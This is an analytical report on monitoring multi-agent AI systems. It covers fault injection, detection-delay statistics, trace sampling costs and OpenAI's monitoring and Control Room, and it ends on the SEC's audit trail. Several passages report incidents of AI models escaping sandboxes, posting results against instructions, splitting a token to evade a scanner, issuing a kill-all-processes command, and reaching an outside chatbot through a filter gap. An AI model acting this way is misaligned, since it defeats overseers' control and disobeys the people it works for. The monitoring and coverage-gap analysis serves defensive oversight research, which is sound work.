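Reruns can be done in advance to avoid repeating them for each new failure. *AgenTracer* used injected faults and reruns with corrected steps to label failed runs, then trained a small model on those labels to identify the faulty step directly from a log. The trained model needs no reruns, but it can only guess from the log. According to figures that Bakish and colleagues collected, it found the exact step in 37.3 percent of the program-assembled runs. Finding the faulty step also doesn't guarantee that correcting it will fix the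 failure. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested this by correcting the steps their method identifies and rerunning the tasks.

### Injecting known faults

Engineers can also work forwards, by causing a fault on purpose and watching where its effects appear. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues present a tool for this, llmmas-otel, in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026). It wraps an existing system and uses OpenTelemetry traces. A developer marks the points where agents exchange messages or call tools and models, and llmmas-otel can inject faults at those points.

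| Where | Faults it can inject |
|---|---|
| Sending a message | Delay, loss, shortened text |
| Receiving a message | Delay, loss |
| Tool call | Delay, missing tool, timeout, malformed result |
| Model call | Delay, rate limit, timeout, network error, malformed reply |

The span where the tool injected a fault keeps its usual place in the trace and is labeled with a description of the fault. An engineer can then compare a normal run and a faulty run side by side.

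The validation covered only delays. Seyedghorban and colleagues added one second either to the first model call in the planning phase or to the message from planner to coder. They did this in a two-agent demonstration and in ChatDev, a larger system in which agents design, write and test software. Each system attempted 30 tasks five times under each of three conditions, including one without a fault, which comes to 450 runs per system. They measured

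amplification = extra running time ÷ injected delay,

so a value of 1 means that a one-second delay made the run one second longer.

| System | Delayed step | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Demonstration | Message | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message | 59.2 | 6.6 |

Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret the ChatDev figures as a small fault cascading through many later steps. This is possible, but a pause does not change the text that the next agent reads, so it is unclear why one second should become 48. The means are also far above the medians, which suggests that a few very long runs dominate them. ChatDev's agents can take a different number of turns each time they attempt a task, and the paper does not report how much the fault-free runs varied. Some or most of the amplification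 could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would show how much apparent amplification arises without a fault.

The experiments did not test lost messages, shortened messages or malformed replies, which seem more likely than a delay to make an agent produce a wrong answer. They also did not test whether the traces help anyone find a fault when they don't already know where it is. The tool does not rank possible causes, so engineers have to compare the traces themselves. It also cannot yet inject faults into shared memory.

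Fault injection shows only how the chosen faults spread. A developer who injects a timeout learns whether the system survives timeouts, but not what happens when an agent reads 1,200 as 12,000.

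## How fast a monitor must be

Engineers can take their time finding the cause of a failure once it is over, but they have a deadline while the fault is still spreading. A simple model of the spread gives a rough estimate of that deadline.

### The time allowed

Suppose an agent picks up a false belief and passes it on. It sends 0.7 messages a minute, and one message in ten convinces the agent that reads it. Each corrupted agent then corrupts 0.07 others per minute, and those corrupt more in turn, so the number doubles about every 10 minutes. If the damage starts at *D*₀ and grows at rate *g*, then after time *t* it has reached

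*D* = *D*₀ × *e*^(*gt*).

To keep it below a limit *D*max, someone or something has to stop the spread within

*T* = ln(*D*max ÷ *D*₀) ÷ *g*.

The growth rate *g* is ln 2, or 0.693, divided by the doubling time. With one corrupted agent at the start, a limit of 100 and a doubling time of exactly 10 minutes, *T* = 4.61 ÷ 0.0693, or about 66 minutes. If the number of corrupted agents doubles every minute, *T* is 6.6 minutes.

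One way to make the principle *M* = *kC* exact is to define the coupling *C* as the growth rate *g* and the monitoring *M* as the required speed of response, 1/*T*. The constant *k* is then 1 ÷ ln(*D*max ÷ *D*₀). If agents message each other twice as often, or are twice as likely to believe each other, the response must be twice as fast.

A looser limit helps surprisingly little. Tolerating 1,000 corrupted agents instead of 100 extends the deadline from 66 minutes to 100.

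The exact proportion holds only if nobody corrects a corrupted agent. Suppose agents also recover, at a rate of 0.035 per minute, so that the net growth rate is 0.07 − 0.035 = 0.035. Doubling the coupling raises the net rate to 0.14 − 0.035 = 0.105, so the response has to be three times as fast. If the coupling drops below 0.035, the fault tends to die out without any response. Telukunta and colleagues want designers to aim for this condition, in which each failure triggers fewer than one more on average.

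The formula also assumes that a fault spreads at its average pace, but a fault that starts in a single agent may begin spreading early or late by chance. If each corrupted agent passes it on at random moments, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 agents are already corrupted when the 66 minutes run out. Cutting that risk to 5 percent requires responding within 51 minutes.

### Other ways a fault can spread

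Exponential growth needs a steady supply of agents that are still unaffected. In a group of *N* agents, the spread slows as fewer remain, and the usual equation for this (logistic growth) gives

*T* = ln[*D*max(*N* − *D*₀) ÷ *D*₀(*N* − *D*max)] ÷ *g*.

Growth is linear if only the first agent spreads the fault. The time allowed is then (*D*max − *D*₀) ÷ *r*, where *r* is the number of agents corrupted per minute. The required speed is still proportional to the rate of spread, but raising the limit tenfold now gives the monitor about ten times as long.

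| How the fault spreads from one agent | Time until it has corrupted 100 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 10 minutes, unlimited agents | 66 minutes |
| The same at first, in a group of 1,000 | 68 minutes |
| The same at first, in a group of 200 | 76 minutes |
| The same at first, in a group of 27 | Never |
| One more agent every 10 minutes | 16.5 hours |

Saturation makes little difference unless the limit is a large share of the group. The AI Village has 27 agents, which could never exceed a limit of 100, so its organisers would need a lower one.

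Some couplings spread an error without any growth period. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, a shared store exposed every agent to a false belief in a single step, and would have done so in a group of any size. A monitor for such a store has to check each entry before any agent reads it.

### Where the time goes

The response has four stages, and together they have to fit within *T*:

- collecting the telemetry
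- detecting the fault in it
- deciding what to do
- stopping the spread

The detection delay covers the first two.

Collection can be slow because components usually send a span when a step finishes, so a 20-minute step may not show up in the trace until it ends. Monitoring by session can cause even longer delays. In March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand described a system at OpenAI that reviewed internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes after they ended. If an agent did something harmful one hour into a six-hour session, the review could come five and a half hours later.

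### Faster detection means more false alarms

A monitor seldom gets one decisive reading. It gets a stream of noisy ones, such as response times or a classifier's scores, and has to judge when the stream has changed. A standard method is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test. For each reading *x*, a program calculates how likely that reading would be during a fault, divides by how likely it would be in normal running, takes the logarithm and adds it to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the program resets it to zero. In the notation of *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), slightly simplified, the rule is

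new total = max(0, old total + ln[*p*₁(*x*) ÷ *p*∞(*x*)]),

where *p*₁ is the probability density with a fault and *p*∞ the density without one. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a set threshold.

Suppose the readings follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises the average to 1. The logarithm is then *x* − 0.5. Readings of 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6 would take the total to 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3. In normal running the average step is −0.5, so the total keeps returning to zero. The fault raises the average step to +0.5, so the total climbs. This average climb of 0.5 nats is the information per reading (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms).

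A higher threshold takes longer to reach, both by chance and because of a real fault. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives the relationship. If the threshold is ln *γ*, false alarms are at least *γ* readings apart on average, and

expected delay ≈ ln *γ* ÷ information per reading.

For one false alarm per million readings, ln *γ* is 13.8, so at 0.5 nats per reading the delay is about 28 readings. This is an approximation, but by a bound in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average delay in this example is at most 32 readings.

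| Average readings between false alarms | At one reading per second | Delay at 0.5 nats | Delay at 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 14 readings | 138 readings |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 28 readings | 276 readings |
| 1,000,000,000 | 32 years | 41 readings | 414 readings |

Halving the delay from 28 readings to 14 therefore multiplies the false alarms by a thousand. CUSUM already has the smallest possible worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms, so a better algorithm would not avoid this. Detecting faults sooner without more false alarms requires more frequent or more informative readings.

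Subtle faults take much longer to detect, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes. In the bell-curve example, a fault that shifts the average half as much carries a quarter of the information, so the delay rises from 28 readings to 111.

Detection delay grows slowly with the number of connections monitored. *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025) includes a non-quantum version of the test that monitors every link in a fibre-optic network at once. Its threshold rises only with the logarithm of the number of links to keep the overall rate of false alarms the same. If an engineer applied this to the 351 pairs that 27 agents form, the delay would rise from 28 readings to about 39. The monitor would still have to collect and process 351 streams, so the extra coupling would mainly increase the computing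 required.

The time needed to collect 28 readings depends on the system. At one reading per second, it is less than half a minute. If the monitor gets one reading per completed task, and each task takes 40 seconds, as in the weather example, it is about 18 minutes, which fits within a 66-minute deadline but not a 6.6-minute one.

These results assume that the engineer knows what both normal and faulty readings look like, and that each reading is independent of the last. Neither assumption is safe with AI agents. Faulty readings are harder to characterize than normal ones because a false belief may barely change the numbers, as the tests of LumiMAS with false documents suggested. The results are best read as a lower limit on the delay for a given kind of reading.

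### Checking before or after an action takes effect

A monitor can avoid the deadline by holding each action until it passes a check. If the check catches a harmful action, the harm never starts, however fast it would have spread. But this also delays every harmless action.

The fastest language-model detector in the LumiMAS tests took 8.4 seconds per decision. At that speed, checking each of 100 actions before it runs would add 14 minutes to a task. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the agents would wait 23 hours for each harmful action the checks could stop. That wait may be justified for large payments or database deletions, but it is hard to justify for opening web pages.

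Developers therefore tend to check selectively. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for AI assistants, in which the system blocks forbidden actions and asks the user to approve sensitive ones. Shared memory is a good place to check, because checking a new entry once protects every agent that might read it.

Checking actions after they happen causes no delay, but some actions cannot be undone. OpenAI gave a model designed for long tasks a public challenge, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The challenge's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly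 closed the submission, but several other participants had already seen it and used the method. One was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the challenge. The leak did little harm, but it shows how information can reach components the developer cannot stop.

Checks on single actions can also miss misbehavior spread over several steps, because each step may look acceptable by itself. The same OpenAI model was trying to get at other systems' private solutions when a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together while the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token.

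After incidents like these, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions while the model works. It can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. This combines features of both approaches, since the model does not wait for a verdict on each step, but the monitor can still interrupt it before it finishes. The model spent an hour searching for a hole, which would have given such a monitor plenty of time to interrupt it.

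OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier incidents. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the misses, however, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out.

### OpenAI's Control Room

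In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system, described in *Control Room*, that tracks every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. A monitor finds a problem and sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
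2. The next time the job asks for output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. The software finds that it does not, and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software caches permissions briefly instead of checking them for every request. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and aims to stop jobs instantly.

If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room works again. Engineers call this failing closed, as opposed to failing open, which would let the jobs continue unsupervised. Failing closed protects against a fault in Control Room itself, but it makes all of OpenAI's frontier research depend on one system. It doesn't help when the monitor misses a problem, because then no order to stop arrives.

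Control Room also acts only on the model's output. Withholding further output would not stop an ordinary program that an agent has already started or recall a message it has already sent.

#### Which stage takes longest

Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the stages before it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets out two 30-minute windows. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring first detects suspicious activity. Quick detectors pass this activity to slower automated investigators. An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

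| Stage | Longest time under the published figures | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From first suspicion to alert | 30 minutes | 49.5% |
| Human review | 30 minutes | 49.5% |
| Stopping the model's output | 35 seconds | 1% |

These are targets and upper limits, and most responses are presumably faster. The total of a little over an hour excludes the time before monitoring detects the fault. If the fault doubles every 10 minutes, less than six of the 66 minutes available remain for detection. If it doubles every minute, either 30-minute window alone is more than four times as long as the time available. Making Control Room instant would hardly change this.

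The 35 seconds needed for the stop start to matter once the other stages are automatic. If detection takes 28 seconds and a program decides at once, the whole response takes about a minute, and the stop accounts for more than half of it. A fault that doubles every minute would grow by half during those 35 seconds.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, before the company announced Control Room, shows how long the stages can take. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an agent in training found a gap in its sandbox's network filter and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The company expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half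 hours after the alert.

Detection therefore took 12 of the roughly 160 minutes between the first question and the stop, or about 7 percent. Most of the remaining time came after a person had acknowledged the alert. An instant alarm would have saved only those 12 minutes. This problem did not multiply, but a fault that doubled every 10 minutes would have doubled 16 times before staff stopped it.

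### Which halts are automatic

According to Phoenix, the monitors that work with Control Room either raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. Pausing a job directly skips the human review.

| Situation | What happens | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor judges the risk serious enough | Monitor has Control Room pause the job | Yes |
| Control Room fails | Software refuses all requests for output | Yes |
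| Long-running session looks suspicious | Monitor pauses it, and the user decides whether to resume | Yes, except for resuming |
| Likely breach of a critical boundary, under the August rules | Teams review the alert, then pause the activity if still in doubt | No |
| Training run of 20 September | Automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run | Intended to be |

Engineers who run ordinary cloud services have also moved towards automatic responses. InfoQ's *Building Reliability into the Cloud* recommends that when a service degrades in one region, an alert should trigger a switch to another region instead of paging a person, and monitoring should then confirm that the service has recovered. A similar check that a job has stopped after being ordered to might have exposed the failure on 20 September within minutes.

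False alarms matter more for agents than for services, because pausing an agent interrupts its work, while switching regions restores a service. The CUSUM figures allow an estimate of the lost time. Suppose a monitor takes one reading per second and pauses the job for 30 minutes at every alarm so a person can review it. With one false alarm per million readings, a job would lose 30 minutes about every 12 days, or 0.2 percent of its time. With one per thousand, it would spend nearly two-thirds of its time paused.

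At the lower rate, false alarms would use up the reviewers' time before they used up the jobs' time. A company with 1,000 such jobs would get about 86 false alarms a day, and if each took the full 30 minutes, reviewing them would take 43 hours of work a day. In the model, raising the threshold until each job has one false alarm per billion readings adds only about 14 seconds to the delay and reduces false alarms to one every 12 days across the whole company.

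Existing monitors of AI agents fall far short of this. LumiMAS raised an alarm on 27 percent of healthy runs, and raising its threshold enough to prevent most of those alarms would probably make it miss many real faults. Until monitors improve, automatic pauses make most sense where a fault could spread faster than a person can review it and where a paused job can resume without losing work.

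## How much to record and what it costs

A monitor can only check what some component has recorded, so its designers have to decide how much to record. Recording uses storage, network bandwidth, computing power and reviewers' time. It also puts private data and passwords into logs where other people may find them.

Some of these costs are much larger than others. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a day, and each task produces 12 spans, like the weather task. (The figures and prices in this example are invented.) If each span and its text take up 10 kilobytes, the company records 120 gigabytes a day, or about 44 terabytes a year. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing a year's records costs less than $900 a month. Sending them to a central store takes an average of 1.4 megabytes a second, which an ordinary office connection could carry.

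Having a model read the records costs about a thousand times as much as storing them. Ten kilobytes of text is roughly 2,500 tokens, and a million tasks a day produce 30 billion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, reading everything once costs $30,000 a day. Human review costs even more per task. If reviewers spend ten minutes on one task in every thousand, the company needs 21 reviewers working eight hours a day.

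Long tasks can increase the storage figure. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the software usually sends it the whole conversation each time. If an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation ends at 200,000 tokens, but the inputs add up to 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million. Software avoids this fiftyfold increase if it stores each message once and puts only a reference to it on later spans.

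### Private data and secrets

Linking records makes them more useful to engineers, but also to anyone who steals them. For example, one agent may handle customers' names and another their debts, so that neither can see both. A trace combines the names and debts in one record, which anyone who breaks into the central store can then read.

A program can mask each account number by replacing it with a code computed from the number and a secret key, so that the same number always produces the same code. An engineer can then see that two agents used different account numbers without seeing either number. But masking can also hide what went wrong. In the invoice example, if codes replaced the quantities, an engineer could see that the reader's figure differed from the invoice, but not that the reader had added a zero.

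Programs that mask secrets usually look for known formats, so they would probably miss a password in an unusual form. For example, an OpenAI model split an authentication token into two disguised pieces, and both would have remained in a log.

Deleting records early limits what a thief can take, but it can also erase the evidence needed to explain a failure discovered late. The longest silent failure in Wu's assistant lasted 60 days. If Wu had deleted logs after 30 days, the records of how that failure began would have been gone before anyone looked for them.

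### Sampling at the start of a task

Sampling reduces all of this overhead. In the simplest version, called head sampling, the first component to receive a task decides at random whether to record it. No component has to produce, send or store spans for skipped tasks.

Sampling works well for common events. If the company records 1 task in 1,000, it has 1,000 traces a day. Suppose 5 percent of all tasks are slow. On 19 days out of 20, the share of slow tasks in the sample will be between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent, which is close enough for most purposes.

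Recording 1 task in 1,000 works badly for rare faults. If a fault affects 10 of the million daily tasks, the company records it on average about once every 100 days (10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 times a day). Even after 100 days, when the fault has affected 1,000 tasks, there is a 37 percent chance that the company has not recorded it once. To get one example a day, the company would have to record 1 task in 10, which is 100 times as many as it records now.

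### When components choose separately

Sampling produces far fewer complete records if each component chooses separately which tasks to keep. Suppose five agents work on every task, and each keeps its spans for a random 10 percent of tasks. If they choose separately, the chance that all five keep the same task is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they share one decision, the chance is 1 in 10. Sharing the decision therefore produces 10,000 times as many complete records for the same storage.

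In general, if each component keeps a random fraction *p*, an interaction among *k* of them leaves a complete record with probability *p*ᵏ.

| Components in the interaction | Each keeps its own 10% | Each keeps its own 90% | All keep the same 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 81% | 1 in 10 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 59% | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 35% | 1 in 10 |

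When components choose separately which tasks to record, tighter coupling requires each of them to record more. To get complete records of 90 percent of interactions, five components must each keep 97.9 percent of tasks, and 27 components must each keep 99.6 percent. Coordinating their choices removes this requirement and is easy to do. The first component can put its decision in the header next to the trace ID, and the others can follow it. Alternatively, every component can apply the same rule to the trace ID, such as recording a task only if its ID ends in 0. All the components then record the same tasks, about one in ten because the IDs are random.

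A shared rule also helps when components can record different shares of tasks. Suppose one component can record 10 percent of tasks and another only 1 percent. If the first records tasks whose IDs end in 0 and the second records those whose IDs end in 00, the first will have recorded every task the second does. The company then has complete records of 1 task in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000 if each component chose tasks independently at random.

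Shared memory brings the problem back because it couples agents across tasks. In the weather example, the agent in trace A read a false limit that the agent in trace B had saved a week earlier. If the company records 10 percent of tasks, it has both traces only 1 time in 100. If the false limit had passed through five tasks, the chance of having all five traces would again be 1 in 100,000.

The obvious remedy is to record every read and write of the shared memory, even when the rest of the task is not sampled. Only 2 of the 12 spans in trace A involve the memory, so this adds fairly little data. An engineer could then find out which task saved the limit of 600 and which tasks read it, but not which web page the search agent had relied on.

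### Sampling at the end of a task

Engineers can also use tail sampling, which means waiting until a task ends before deciding whether to keep its trace. Every component sends all its spans to a collector, which holds them until the task ends and then applies a rule. The collector might keep the trace of every task that returned an error or took more than two minutes, and a random 1 percent of the rest. If the rare fault produces an error, the company now records all ten cases a day.

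Tail sampling saves storage but not network traffic, because every span still travels to the collector. The collector also needs enough memory for all the tasks in progress. At a million tasks a day and 40 seconds per task, about 460 are running at any moment, and their finished spans take up roughly 28 megabytes. If each task ran for six hours, with tasks starting and producing spans at the same rates, 250,000 would be running and their spans would fill about 8 terabytes. The memory needed grows with the square of a task's length, so tail sampling suits short website requests much better than long-running agents.

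The rule also has to detect trouble by the time the task ends. A rule based on errors and delays would have missed most of the silent failures in Wu's assistant. Warnings about the agents' behaviour are more effective. In the study by Li, Yan and colleagues, keeping every run with at least one warning would have retained half the runs and 84 percent of the failed ones. But in the weather example, nothing had gone wrong when trace B ended. The harm came a week later, in a different task, and the company would probably have discarded the trace by then.

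A classifier can be better than a fixed rule for selecting traces. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the most valuable data for evaluating a model's safety. If a similar method selected the company's 1,000 daily traces, and these included half of the ten faults, engineers would have five examples a day instead of one every 100 days. The method would presumably do worse on faults unlike earlier ones, which is a reason to keep some traces at random as well.

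Anyone who counts events in such a store has to correct for the rule. If 1 percent of a million daily tasks trigger it and the collector keeps 1 percent of the others, the store holds 10,000 suspicious tasks and 9,900 ordinary ones a day, so about half of all tasks look suspicious. To recover the true figure of 1 percent, the analyst has to count each ordinary trace 100 times.

### Recovering details after a fault

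A third method keeps full records on each component and collects them only when needed, so most never cross the network. Each component writes to a fixed block of its own memory and overwrites the oldest records once the block is full. When a detector finds a problem, it sends the trace ID to all the components that worked on the task, and they send back whatever records of it they still have.

The method works only if someone notices the fault before the components overwrite the evidence. Each component needs storage equal to its write rate multiplied by the detection delay. A component that writes 1 megabyte a second fills 10 gigabytes in under three hours. At that rate, recording all of Wu's shortest silent failure, which lasted 13 hours, would take 47 gigabytes, and recording the longest would take more than 5 terabytes.

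Tight coupling can make faults easier to trace, because a fault that spreads within seconds often causes visible trouble while the buffers still hold a record of how it began. Coupling is looser when an entry sits in shared memory for a week before an agent reads it, but the entry is much harder to trace from the buffers.

| Time of the decision | What it saves | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
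| Start of the task | Computing, network traffic and storage | Rare faults |
| End of the task | Storage | Faults that look like success |
| After an alarm | Network traffic and storage | Faults that someone notices late |

### Staged monitoring

Recording a task does not reveal a fault until someone or something examines the record. Since reading costs so much more than storing, developers often examine records in stages. A cheap check looks at everything, and a costly check looks only at what the cheap one flags. If the cheap check costs a fraction *a* of the original work, flags a fraction *f* of it, and the costly check takes *b* times as much computing as the work it examines, then

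monitoring overhead = *a* + *f* × *b*.

Suppose a first check uses 2 percent as many resources as the original work and escalates 3 percent of activity to a second check, which uses six times as many resources as the original work. The overhead is 2% + 3% × 6 = 20%, compared with 600% for running the second check on everything.

The overhead depends mostly on how much activity the cheap check flags. If it flagged 6 percent of activity, the total overhead would rise to 38 percent. Flagging less saves money but misses more faults, and the expensive check can't catch them later because it examines only flagged activity. If each check catches 90 percent of the faults it examines, the two together catch 81 percent.

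Checking in stages also saves reviewers' time. Suppose 100 of a million actions are harmful, and the cheap check escalates 30,000 actions, including 90 of the harmful ones. The costly check confirms 81 of those 90 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the escalated harmless actions, about 299. Reviewers then have 380 cases, which take about 63 hours at ten minutes each. Without the costly check, they would have 30,000 cases, which would take 5,000 hours.

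Coupling adds more overhead to the second stage than to the first. The first-stage check can look at each agent separately, but an investigator who wants to know whether five agents misled one another has to read all five histories. If that multiplies the second stage's overhead by five, the total overhead in the example rises from 20 to 92 percent. The increase is smaller if the five agents set off alerts about the same event and the investigator handles those alerts together.

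### OpenAI's overhead

In August 2026, OpenAI described a system of this kind, with quick detectors and slower investigators. The detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. The investigators use progressively more computing to examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

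OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it), and says the figure varies substantially between workloads. The investigators probably use most of this compute, because a simple detector needs very little. The model has to compute its internal activity anyway, and the detector only multiplies some of the resulting numbers by fixed weights and adds them up. A detector that reads 10,000 numbers does about 10,000 multiplications, while a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token does about 100 billion.

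The 20 percent overhead applies only to the work OpenAI monitors. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its inference, the overhead would be 5 percent of the total. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose what share it monitors, and a spokesperson said customers would not pay for the monitoring.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), a fuller description published on 29 October 2026, divides the system into four layers that run before any person responds: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The formula gains a term for each added layer, and each term includes the fractions that all the earlier layers passed on. The last layer can therefore be very expensive per case and still add little to the total cost.

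*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research papers from January 2026, describes similar designs from two other developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their systems first run probes that need little compute, then escalate to a language model. Both target people who misuse a model, not agents that misbehave on their own. Google DeepMind's version examines only the model's inputs, while Anthropic's examines inputs and outputs together. A check on inputs alone could not have caught o3's invented contact list until o3 passed it to another agent.

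Monitoring can also disrupt users' work. OpenAI extended similar monitoring to outside customers of Astra, the first model it judged to have critical cybersecurity capabilities. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warns that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review an action before the agent continues. For programs that use the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops instead.

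### How much OpenAI's monitoring covered

In March 2026, OpenAI said that the system it used to review sessions after they ended covered 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. Most of the remainder came from custom and local setups. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the system read the agents' reasoning and tool use and sent suspicious cases to people.

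Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, later spent three weeks checking the coverage by studying OpenAI's code and interviewing its staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They assessed the system as it was up to 21 July 2026, so their results do not describe the August version.

*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an estimated 99.2 percent of traffic from internal Codex agents was eligible for monitoring, close to OpenAI's own figure of 99.9 percent. For all agents running on OpenAI's strongest models, the estimate was between 75 and 94 percent. OpenAI's figure therefore applied to the best-covered kind of work.

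| Period | Work | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Internal coding traffic | 99.9%, by OpenAI's count |
| Up to July 2026 | Internal Codex agents | 99.2% eligible |
| Up to July 2026 | All agents on OpenAI's strongest models | 75–94% eligible |
| From August 2026 | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required for all |
| From August 2026 | All use of Astra with tools | Required for all |

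The monitor did not check all eligible traffic. When an agent runs out of room for new text, it condenses its memory, and the monitor skipped those events. Constantin reports that this left about 10 percent of eligible Codex traffic unchecked from May to July, and that OpenAI, which already knew of the problem, fixed it during the exercise. If the 99.2 percent figure applies to the same months, the monitor examined about 89 percent of Codex traffic.

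A gap like this is worse than random gaps of the same size. If a monitor skips a random 10 percent of events, a fault that occurs three times has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping every check. But a monitor that always skips the same kind of event will never catch a fault confined to those events, however often it recurs. An agent could also easily drop a warning or record a guess as a fact when it condenses its memory.

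OpenAI and Constantin give different accounts of how reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, was monitored before August. OpenAI says it focused its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on their largest reinforcement-learning runs, but did not cover every run with tools. Constantin says the monitor that the outside researchers studied did not cover reinforcement learning at all when they arrived. Both accounts can be true only if OpenAI monitored its training runs with a separate system.

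The August rules are requirements, so they do not show how much of the work the monitoring actually covers. OpenAI's safety report on Astra goes further and lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories" among its internal protections. A trajectory is everything the model reads, writes and does during a task. Given the earlier figures, monitoring described as "universal" may still miss some of the work.

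### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC ordered after the Flash Crash to track US share trading, is perhaps the most ambitious record of any large coupled system. Sampling would work badly here because investigators may need to see any given order, and an order can pass through many firms. Recording everything is expensive, and the records still don't arrive until the next morning.

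The cost has also been hard to predict. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026), a summary of an SEC request for comments, the 2016 estimate was $55.8 million a year. The 2025 budget was more than $248 million, over four times as much, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. Building the system had already cost more than $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*.

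Cloud hosting, the rental of computers and storage, makes up about half of the 2026 budget of CAT LLC, the company that runs the audit trail. The company's *2025 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) lists hosting costs of $36.4 million for the first quarter of 2025 and $24.1 million for the third. Its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) lists $21.4 million for the first quarter of 2026 and $18.7 million for the second. Hosting costs have therefore roughly halved in a little over a year, which suggests that the original arrangement was far from the cheapest possible.

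Much of the dispute is about who should pay. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that let the exchanges pass costs on to their members, the brokers. The trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group sued, and on 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court unanimously struck the plan down. The judges found that the SEC lacked a sufficient basis for letting the exchanges do this, according to WatersTechnology's *CAT funding plan struck down by US appeals court*. The court put its decision on hold so that the SEC could analyse the economic effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). That September the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the system had to become more efficient, and the agency moved to cut the cost of running it.

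The argument continued in February 2026, when the SEC declined to act immediately to stop the operators from spending money they had collected under the old plan (Corso, 2026, *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*). The 2026 budget projects only $15.1 million in new fees, about a tenth of the year's costs, so the operators presumably expect to cover most of the rest with money they had already collected.

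In March the SEC approved a new funding plan that bases fees on the number of shares traded, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves New Fee Model for Stock Trade Audit Trail* (2026). The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026) sets out a proposed fee for brokers under the plan, which covers costs from May to December.

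In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, still objects to cost overruns and to the privacy and data risks of keeping so much trading information in one database. It wants the SEC to run the audit trail itself and pay for it from the budget Congress grants the agency.

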